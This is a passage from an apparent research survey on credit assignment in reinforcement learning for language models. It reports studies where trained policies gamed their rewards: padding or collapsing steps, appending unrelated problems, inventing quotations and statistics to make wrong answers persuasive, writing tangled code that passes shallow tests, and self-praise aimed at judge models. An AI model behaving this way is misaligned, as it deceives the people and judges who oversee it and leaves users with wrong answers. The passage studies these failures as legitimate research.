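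Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Instead of using annotators, Math-Shepherd has a model continue from each step several times and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Work on credit assignment has also spread well beyond step labels and beyond maths. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 21 concern reasoning and 31 concern models that act over many turns, at least in part.

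### Sound steps and steps that make progress

A human annotator judges whether a step is sound in itself, while a label from sampled continuations estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that step, so the two can differ. A line that restates the question is sound but makes no progress towards the answer. A clumsy or even mistaken line may do no harm if the model usually corrects it.

Lightman and colleagues met this problem while collecting data. Their labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was correct and reasonable but did not advance the solution. In an early phase, each solution continued from a step the labellers had accepted, which could be a neutral one if there was nothing better. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution".

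*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step reward should measure progress, defined as how much the step changes the chance of a right final answer. The chance after the step is a poor reward because it also depends on the quality of everything before the step. A step that lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position may still leave it higher than a step that raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. Rewarding the chance itself would then favour the harmful step.

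Rewarding the chance of success also encourages padding. Setlur and colleagues report runs that rewarded each step according to how often a much stronger model could finish the problem from there. The stronger model could succeed from almost anywhere, so a step that only repeated the question received nearly the full reward. This step reward made the openings of responses worse, as the trained policies wrote nothing but rephrasings of the question and failed to solve it. Rewarding the change in the chance of success would have given those rephrasings no reward.

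### What exact credit pays an opening

Setlur and colleagues point out that if progress means the change in the policy's own chance of success, paying for it adds nothing to the outcome reward. The reason is simple addition. Write $V_0$ for the value of the prompt and $V_t$ for the value after token $t$, so that $V_T$ is the final reward $R$. If each token receives the change in value that it causes, the payments add up to

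$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = R - V_0$$

because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The constant $V_0$ depends only on the prompt, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest total payment. The best policy is the same as before.

The equality also holds for each token choice. For example, the first token receives the average reward of responses that begin with it, minus $V_0$, and uniform credit gives it the same amount on average.

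In the confident-or-plain example from the first section, average approval is 0.68 before the first word, 0.74 after a confident opening and 0.62 after a plain one. The rewards under exact credit would be as follows.

| Opening | Payment for the opening | Payment for then answering rightly | Payment for then answering wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.74 − 0.68 = +0.06 | 0.90 − 0.74 = +0.16 | 0.50 − 0.74 = −0.24 |
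| Plain | 0.62 − 0.68 = −0.06 | 0.90 − 0.62 = +0.28 | 0.20 − 0.62 = −0.42 |

Exact credit gives the confident opening +0.06 for making the judge more lenient, the same as it received on average when one number covered the whole response, but without the noise. A plain opening gets −0.06 every time under exact credit, whereas uniform credit gives it +0.32 or −0.68, depending on the judge's verdict. Under an approval reward, a model would therefore learn the persuasive opening sooner and more reliably with finer credit. Under a correctness reward, both openings in the example would get exactly zero, which would remove the chance drift that uniform credit allows.

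In the table, a right answer earns 0.70 more than a wrong one after a plain opening, but only 0.40 more after a confident one. So as the confident opening becomes more common, training pushes the rest of the response less strongly towards a right answer. The same happens with uniform credit, but the noise makes it harder to see.

### Progress measured with another policy

Rewarding a policy for its own progress adds no new incentive, so Setlur and colleagues measured progress with a second policy, called the prover. They sampled solutions from the prover, had it continue many times from each step, and counted the right answers. They then trained a network to predict the prover's chance of success from any partial solution. During reinforcement learning, each step earned the usual outcome reward plus a bonus proportional to the predicted change in the prover's chance of success.

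The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 5% after another, the difference is hard to detect. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best would succeed about 34% and 19% of the time, which makes the difference about three times as large. But on an easier problem, where the policy succeeds 50% and 30% of the time, a prover with 32 attempts would almost always succeed after either step, so its success rate would not distinguish them.

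Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH, using the bonus with provers of moderate strength. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome reward alone, and the models reached the outcome-only level with about a sixth as much training. Earlier automatic step rewards had added only 1–2%. The smaller model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the policy soon overtook it. The researchers attribute the gain to better exploration, because the bonus reinforces a promising step even when the rest of the solution fails, whereas an outcome reward makes every step of a failed solution less likely.

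The prover's changes also add up to the final reward minus a constant, so they would leave the best policy unchanged if each step received credit for all the bonuses that came after it. But in Setlur and colleagues' update formula, a step receives only its own bonus and the final reward it leads to. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after opening A and 70% after opening B, while the prover succeeds 90% and 80% of the time. The average final reward is 0.10 higher after B, and the bonus is 0.10 higher for A, so a bonus with a weight above 1 would train the policy towards A, the opening it handles worse. A related condition in their theory is that the prover must not rank steps too differently from the policy.

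### Continuing from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept the policy's own value and tried to estimate it properly. PPO's learned value model is unreliable on long solutions. A language model offers an alternative that a robot does not, because it can return to any earlier point simply by reading the text up to there again. VinePPO works in four steps:

1. The policy writes a solution, which the algorithm divides into reasoning steps.
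2. At the boundary before each step, the policy reads the partial solution and writes nine fresh continuations. The share that reach the right answer is the estimated value at that point.
3. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Every token in the step gets this advantage.
4. PPO updates the policy on the original solution. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the algorithm then discards them.

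The researchers tested VinePPO against PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on GSM8K and MATH, using models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets. Because it generates extra text, each round of training took up to five times as long with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But on MATH it matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates with the small model and about a third as many with the large one, so it reached that accuracy in less time overall. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so credit assignment is the likely cause of the gain.

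To see how the estimates went wrong, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each point and treated the resulting success rate as the true value. They then gave PPO's value model five possible next steps and checked whether it rated the best one highest. For most of training it did little better than chance, while VinePPO's estimates were usually highest for the best step. Most steps made hardly any difference to the chance of success, which agrees with the token-swapping experiments, where a small share of choices accounted for most of the gain from training.

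Nine continuations are a small sample. In the confident-or-plain example, sampling nine before and nine after the confident opening would give an estimate of +0.06 with a standard error of about 0.21. That is about half the spread of 0.44 under uniform credit, so reaching the same certainty would take about a quarter as many responses. VinePPO's errors are largest early in a solution, when the outcome is least certain, and shrink as the outcome becomes clearer, so the first step gets the least precise credit. Zhang adds that rereading a partial text does not restore the exact state the model was in when it first wrote it, which adds some noise.

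### Spreading a reward model's score over the response

When the reward comes from a reward model rather than an answer checker, an algorithm can reward individual tokens without extra sampling. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RED, in which the reward model scores every partial response from the first token onward. Each token's reward is the score of the text up to and including that token, minus the score of the text before it. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response.

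As the previous section explained, an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text can be close to arbitrary. This matters less if the algorithm credits each token with the sum of all rewards from its position onward. That sum equals the final score minus the score of the text before the token. Since the token had no influence on the text before it, the second term works as a baseline and does not change the average update, even if it is nonsense. If the algorithm relies mainly on nearby rewards, this no longer holds, and an opening that the reward model overrates in isolation would gain from the error.

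Hu and colleagues instead propose starting from GRPO's single advantage for the whole response and giving some tokens more weight than others. They set the weights by using the slope of the reward model's score to estimate how the score would change if the policy made one token more likely while the rest of the response stayed the same. A token that seems to raise the score gets more weight in a better-than-average response and less in a worse-than-average one.

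The weights stay positive and average 1 within each response, but they can still change the incentive. Suppose an opening makes no difference to the average reward, and half the responses that begin with it have an advantage of +1 and half have −1. Uniform credit gives the opening zero on average. If its weight is 1.5 in the good responses and 0.5 in the bad ones, it gains 0.5 on average. The slope roughly measures the opening's direct effect on the reward model's score. Such a method could therefore reinforce an opening that directly raises the score more than its contribution to the total reward justifies.

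In tests on general instructions, the weighted method scored higher than GRPO with both model families tested. The researchers trained on preferences, and all four of their measures were scores or preferences from a judge, so the tests could not distinguish better answers from more pleasing wording.

### A value model that reads other attempts

The most recent of these methods goes back to a learned value model and gives it better information. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, reason that an ordinary value model has to guess two things from a partial solution: what the right answer is, and how the policy is likely to continue. Other attempts at the same problem reveal a good deal about both. Their method has four steps:

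1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each training problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. The value model reads the other solutions and their marks. It learns to predict, at every token of a given solution, whether that solution will turn out right.
3. The researchers freeze the value model. It then estimates values for 1,024 solutions, each to a different problem, again with other attempts in view.
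4. PPO updates the policy, giving each token the change in estimated value from one token to the next.

The value model must not have access to the ending of the solution it is valuing. If it did, it would predict the reward correctly from the first word, the value would never change, and no token would receive credit. Manvi and colleagues also tested a value model that was given the complete solution and its mark. It fitted the training data perfectly, but its values did not correlate with those of the proper version.

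They checked the estimates at nine points in each of 16 solutions, using eight continuations per point as the standard. The error was 0.08 in the first third of a solution, 0.12 in the middle and 0.02 in the last third, compared with 0.17, 0.29 and 0.05 for a value model that was given only the problem and the partial solution. That ordinary value model was least accurate in the middle and most accurate near the end, whereas in the VinePPO study errors grew steadily as solutions went on. It isn't clear whether learned values are generally better or worse for openings than for later text.

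The policy's accuracy depended heavily on PPO's $\lambda$ setting. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the advantages are based mostly on the actual reward, and at $\lambda = 0$, entirely on the value model's estimates.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% |
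| PPO, value model with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% |
| PPO, value model with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% |

With $\lambda$ at 0, the ordinary value model removed most of the benefit of training, while the better-informed one produced the best results in the table. The comparison between them is fair because both were trained on the same large set of existing solutions. GRPO did not use that set, so its score is harder to compare with theirs. The experiment covered only one small model and a single round of training. In a longer run, the value model would need updating because the policy it describes keeps changing.

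Accurate token credit is evidently possible and very useful. But at this setting the final reward never reaches the first word directly. The opening's credit comes from the value model's predictions, so the adding-up argument preserves the incentive only as far as those predictions are right.

### Gaming a judge of steps

When a reward judges each step on its own, the step rewards need not add up to the final reward. For example, a policy might begin either by restating the question, which is always sound and leads to a right answer half the time, or with a substitution that is sound 80% of the time and leads to a right answer 70% of the time. An outcome reward favours the substitution, while a reward for the soundness of the first step favours the restatement.

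The strength of this effect on the opening depends on whether the first step also receives credit for later ones. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they trained with their step model. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one regardless of what came afterwards, which is a simple form of myopic training. The resulting accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the outcome model's. However, they trained for at most five rounds, and longer optimisation against a judge gives a policy more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

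In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) documented several such weaknesses. They trained reward models with 14 billion parameters to judge each step of a solution and then give an overall verdict. They used these models to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under GRPO. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps that the reward model judged correct. The Qwen model learned to inflate the number of steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, splitting simple additions into several calculations.

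A 19-step solution with one bad step has 94.7% of its steps correct, and lengthening it to 39 steps with still only one bad step brings that to 97.4%. This raises the reward by only about 0.01. But GRPO commonly divides by the spread of a group's rewards, so if every response gets the same verdict, a difference of 0.01 can decide which ones training reinforces.

Another version of the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy did the opposite, putting the entire solution into a single step. The rule for combining step scores therefore determines how the policy exploits the reward. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together when they picked solutions. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.83 for 19 steps and 0.68 for 39, so training against it would favour short solutions, whether or not they were better.

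The most damaging failure occurred when Rahman and colleagues set no rules for the format of a response. The policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero. This happened within 50 to 100 training updates with the two reward models that judged steps, and at about update 400 with a third that gave only an overall verdict. The weakness therefore came from using a learned judge at all, and judging steps did not remove it. Training did teach the policy to game the reward, but the gaming appeared at the end of the response rather than in its opening.

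Strict formatting rules stopped the appended problems. With those rules, training on only the best reward model's overall verdict gave an average score of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on a program's check of the final answer. The verdict gave every token in a response the same credit, so the improvement came from a better verdict rather than finer credit. Another version also used the step judgements, withholding reward from bad steps in successful solutions and blame from good steps in failed ones. It scored 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Under this rule, training never makes a first step less likely if it is judged correct, however often the solutions that follow it fail.

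*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned judges of steps bring back the weakness that checking answers by program had removed, and proposes checking steps by program as well. *LeanPRM* does this in part by using Lean-based labels, but a learned model still makes the final judgement. A perfect checker could not be fooled by an appended problem or a false step. But it would still accept a restatement of the question as correct, so a policy rewarded for every sound step could continue to open with one.

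## Human approval and persuasive wrong answers: a disputed experiment

Policies can learn to exploit a reward model that judges maths badly, as the appended problems showed. People are imperfect judges too, so a policy that learns from their approval might make its wrong answers more convincing rather than less frequent. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape policies, called it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a flawed reward can do. Three other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment's code that change what it shows about approval rewards.

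### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems that the policy had to solve in Python. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

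The researchers started from two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained each one to imitate good examples, then used PPO to raise its reward. For the passages, they ran PPO with two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments on such passages. The *general* one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses.

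The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because a pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The reward matched human verdicts almost as closely as two people's verdicts matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). It is technically a correctness reward with a poor checker, used as a stand-in for human approval.

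To measure real approval, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They judged responses to 250 questions from each dataset without knowing whether a response came from the policy before or after PPO. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so the readers did not have time to check a whole argument against the passage.

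### Where the extra approval went

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

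The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after PPO. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

Evaluators' mistakes consist of wrong answers they approved and right answers they rejected. If, with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, mistakes rose by 7.4 and right answers fell by 1.8, then approved wrong answers must have risen by 9.3 points and approved right answers by only 0.1. Almost all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

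Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after PPO than before, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The researchers had also dismissed readers who performed very poorly during a training phase, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining evaluators put in at least as much effort after PPO as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

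### How the wrong answers persuaded

Wen and colleagues compared responses with the evaluators' comments to find out why the wrong answers had become more convincing. The policy invented evidence before and after PPO, but the evidence it invented before PPO was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with invented statistics about economic benefits, presented as quotations. One evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained policy was also better at choosing real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

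Its arguments also became more consistent. Before PPO, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to notice. After PPO, the arguments tended to support one option throughout, and their logical gaps were harder to see.

The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied on running tests rather than reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear layout let people find the error. Other researchers have reported different tactics, including vague wording and self-praise aimed at judge models.

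### The same training with a correctness reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness, given only when the policy chose the right option or wrote a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers also rose much less than under the original rewards.

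On the passage questions, evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. The correctness reward did so little for the explanations because the policy stated its choice before arguing for it. Once the policy has written "Answer B", nothing in the argument can change the correctness reward. The value therefore stays constant from that point on, every token of the argument has a true advantage of zero, and the reward gives no signal for improving the argument. An approval reward also arrives at the end of the response, but it can train the argument as well as the choice, because the judge reads the argument.

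Programs don't have this division, because any line can make a program fail a test. For programs, the correctness reward made evaluators more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

This contrast in the appendix helps separate the effects of approval and correctness rewards. Most of the persuasive effect disappeared when the reward changed, so PPO alone did not make the policy persuasive. But the rewards for the passage questions differed in more than their type. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, whereas neither reward model saw the passage when it scored the policy's responses.

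### A story that neither the policy nor the judge could read

Other researchers discovered the missing passages when they tried to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the published code on the passage questions with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But they also noticed that the trained policy picked the same letter in about 98% of its responses, either always A or always B. The starting model from the original code already picked B 88.5% of the time.

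The researchers then found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. Llama 2 has a limit of 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code left most of that space unused.

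The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response. The task-specific model had also been trained on human verdicts made without access to the passages. Neither model could check a quotation, so an invented one could receive as high a reward as a real one.

A judge like this removes most of the reward for being right. In the confident-or-plain example, after a plain opening, a right answer earned 0.70 more than a wrong one, so raising accuracy from 50% to 70% would add 0.14 to the average reward. If the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the same improvement adds nothing. The policy can then earn more only by making its responses more convincing, whether they are right or wrong.

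The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, truncating roughly 30–35% of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length may have favoured dense programs, which are harder to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

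They also say that the original paper never mentions the missing information, which is almost true. A table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could not have worked out what either model received.

### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy with these faults removed, again with the general reward on the passage questions. They made three main changes:

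1. They gave the complete passage to both the policy and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens.
3. They rewrote the prompts, so that the policy reasoned first and gave its answer last, and the reward model was told to judge the argument by its evidence.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, and the policy used both letters fairly evenly. Training on users' preferences, the same kind of approval data as before, could therefore make a policy right more often once the policy and the judge could read the material.

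To isolate the effect of the passages, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on access to the passages.

The researchers define reward hacking as a rise in the trained reward while true accuracy falls. By this definition, it did not return in the same run, even though both faults did. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to those faults, but either the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. The researchers did not test which.

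Their definition may also miss cases where the reward rises and accuracy stays at chance, but the policy is learning to make its wrong answers more convincing. In the original experiment, accuracy fell only from about 52% to about 50%, a difference of four or five questions out of 250. Only human evaluators could show whether the arguments in the new runs had become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward or the programming experiment with the faults corrected.

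They consider it "clearly true" in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly standard RLHF, which relies on annotators' preferences, produces the behaviour.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors' reply appears in an earlier version of the critique, which Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025. The conference version leaves it out. The original authors do not dispute the technical findings, but they defend the design and stand by the claim that the deception was unintended.

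According to the reply, the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. The original authors describe the trained policy as a *model organism*, a model built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also say popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face this problem. They never prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, although they accept that "intentionality is a spectrum".

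Their defence of the judge is partly convincing, because people in a hurry do rely on how plausible an argument sounds. But the evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them. The reply also cites earlier debate experiments in which judges could not read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in at least one of those experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater.

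Hiding most of the passage from the policy is harder to justify, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. The original paper contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that had used unusual training to produce misleading models. If the flaws were deliberate, this experiment has more in common with those studies than the paper suggested.

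One result does support the original distinction between intended and unintended deception. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It was almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained policy. The two models clearly differed in some way, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would have produced the RLHF-trained one.

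### What the human results still support

The critique does not undermine the finding that evaluators approved many more wrong answers after PPO, and no one has shown those counts to be mistaken. It does change the explanation for the results on the passage questions. The experiment shows that PPO can make wrong answers more convincing when the judge cannot check them and the policy usually lacks the information to answer correctly. It is poor evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF, and *The Policy Cliff* was wrong to treat it as a real-world demonstration.

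The programming result is stronger, but it concerns a different kind of persuasion and provides little evidence about persuasive wording. The policy learned from a weak automatic test rather than from people's preferences, and its programs then misled people who relied on similar tests. This supports the claim that training a policy to pass shallow checks can also defeat human checks of the same kind.

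Correctness improved in the control run, which rewarded only the right choice. This is surprising if the policy usually lacked the information it needed. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy must have learned from the minority that were still sufficient, or from clues in the questions and options. It could then have improved at least a little under the approval rewards too, but the judge's approval gave it almost no incentive to. In that case, the missing text would have harmed the judging more than it harmed the policy.

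### The verdict comes first

Neither team measured which part of a response was persuasive, but the format gives some indication. The printed responses to passage questions open with a sentence such as "I think Answer B is right" both before and after PPO, so the reward did not create the habit of answering first. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original prompt asked for the answer first, and the policy had learned this format by imitation before PPO.

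The letter was the only part of that sentence that PPO could readily change, and in the rerun the model ended up almost always choosing the same one. The opening therefore changed during training, but the change is unlikely to be persuasive framing, since evaluators had no obvious reason to find B more convincing than A. Chance drift is a more natural explanation, because a judge that cannot tell which option is right rewards the two letters about equally. The starting model's strong preference for B would have made this drift easier.

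The tactics that Wen and colleagues describe all come after the response has stated its answer. The format made the policy commit to an answer in its opening sentence, and PPO made the policy better at defending that answer. Before PPO, evaluators could sometimes tell that the opening sentence was wrong because the argument drifted toward the other option. This happened less often after PPO. The programs had no opening sentence, so the programming result cannot show that the reward made openings persuasive.

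Written reasoning also can't improve a verdict that comes before it. The corrected experiment put the reasoning first, so useful reasoning could lead to a better answer and earn reward through later tokens. This may have contributed to the rise in accuracy, although reasoning first did not help much when the passages were missing. The new order would not settle whether reward makes openings persuasive. The prompt asked for an assertive tone and promised points for giving good context "in the opening statement", so a persuasive opening could come from following those instructions.

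Researchers could measure the opening's direct effect by moving the verdict in the trained policy's wrong answers from the first line to the last, leaving the argument unchanged. If evaluators then approved fewer of these answers, reading the verdict first would be part of what had persuaded them. If approval stayed the same, the verdict's position would not matter, and evaluators would have been persuaded by the argument or by the presence of a verdict.

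## Judge models and answers that praise themselves

The people in that experiment had minutes to judge each answer, but a training run produces responses far faster than people can read them, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Many give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for what a good response to a particular prompt should include or avoid. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions, where a good response has to meet several criteria and no program can simply check the answer.

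### Many criteria, one number

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give a typical formula. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points earned divided by the sum of all positive points:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. One of their prompts is about how the pH of water depends on temperature. Under its rubric, a response earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with a temperature. If these were the only criteria, a response that met the first and third would earn 14 of 23 points, or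 0.61.

The rubric divides the score by topic, but not by position in the response, so GRPO gives all of the response's sentences the same credit, even those that met no criterion. The judge also reads the whole response before it decides on any criterion, so a sentence claiming that the answer is complete could affect several decisions.

### A judge with a planted weakness

When a judge's scores rise during training, it is hard to tell whether the answers improved or the policy found a weakness in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately planting a weakness. In their training environment, CHERRL, a clean judge scores each response against a rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects one chosen feature. The policy learns from the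 total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. For each set of prompts, they planted biases towards particular words, a particular layout, blessing phrases, and explicit self-praise, one at a time. The clean judge probably has biases of its own, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average.

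The researchers combined two measures to decide when the policy had begun to exploit a bias. The first was the average bonus per response, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so the policy reaches these thresholds when 16%, 20% and 24% of its responses earn it. The second was the share of top-scoring responses in which a fixed text pattern detected the feature, with four thresholds from 15% to 30%. For each of the 12 pairs of thresholds, the researchers found the first training step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, passed their thresholds. The most common of these 12 steps was the *onset*.

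| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
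| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Never | – | – |

The policy learned to exploit six of the eight biases. It never exploited the bias towards blessing phrases on VerInstruct, although it learned to exploit the same bias on HealthBench sooner than any other. A policy can only learn to repeat what it sometimes writes, and the researchers suggest that blessings are rare in responses to VerInstruct prompts, whereas a reassuring farewell fits naturally at the end of health advice.

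Self-praise took the longest to appear on both sets of prompts, but then spread quickly. For every bias except layout, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset. The layout was also the hardest feature for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and self-praise in 95%.

### Why self-praise took longer

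The researchers explain the delay with an *odds ratio*, which compares how common a feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and used only the first 60 training steps. If 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the odds of self-praise would be 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio would be about 0.54, which is close to the ratios they measured for self-praise.

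The clean reward reinforces a feature that usually accompanies good answers, even without a bonus, and discourages one that usually accompanies bad answers. This agrees with the table, where a lower odds ratio always goes with a later onset within each set of prompts.

But the odds ratio may not predict onset in general. The researchers reran two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the pattern held, but their figures don't support this when the two settings are compared with each other. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench word bias had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the VerInstruct layout bias had a higher ratio of 0.88 but a later onset at step 316. The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1.0. Cause and effect may also run the other way for the fastest biases. If the feature and the clean score both rise during the first 60 steps, pooling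 those steps makes the two look related.

The size of the bonus also suggests that something else caused much of the delay. If responses with self-praise scored 0.1 lower on the rubric, they would still earn 0.4 more in total, so training would favour self-praise from the start. A more likely cause is that self-praise was rare. If 1% of responses contain a feature and GRPO compares eight responses at a time, only about 8% of groups contain an example of it. The odds ratio doesn't reflect this effect because it doesn't measure how common a feature is overall.

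### What the policy lost

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested the policies on other benchmarks. On IFBench, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct with only the clean judge raised this to 33.3, but the score fell to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus and to 27.3 with the bonuses for words and layout. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise was the only bias that left the model worse than before training on both benchmarks.

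A third benchmark, Arena-Hard, uses a language model to compare pairs of answers. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, slightly above the untrained model (10.3) and two points above the cleanly trained one (8.5). The researchers suspect that the evaluator rewards some of the same features as the biased judge. An evaluation that relies on a similar judge could therefore miss the damage.

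### Self-certification without a planted bias

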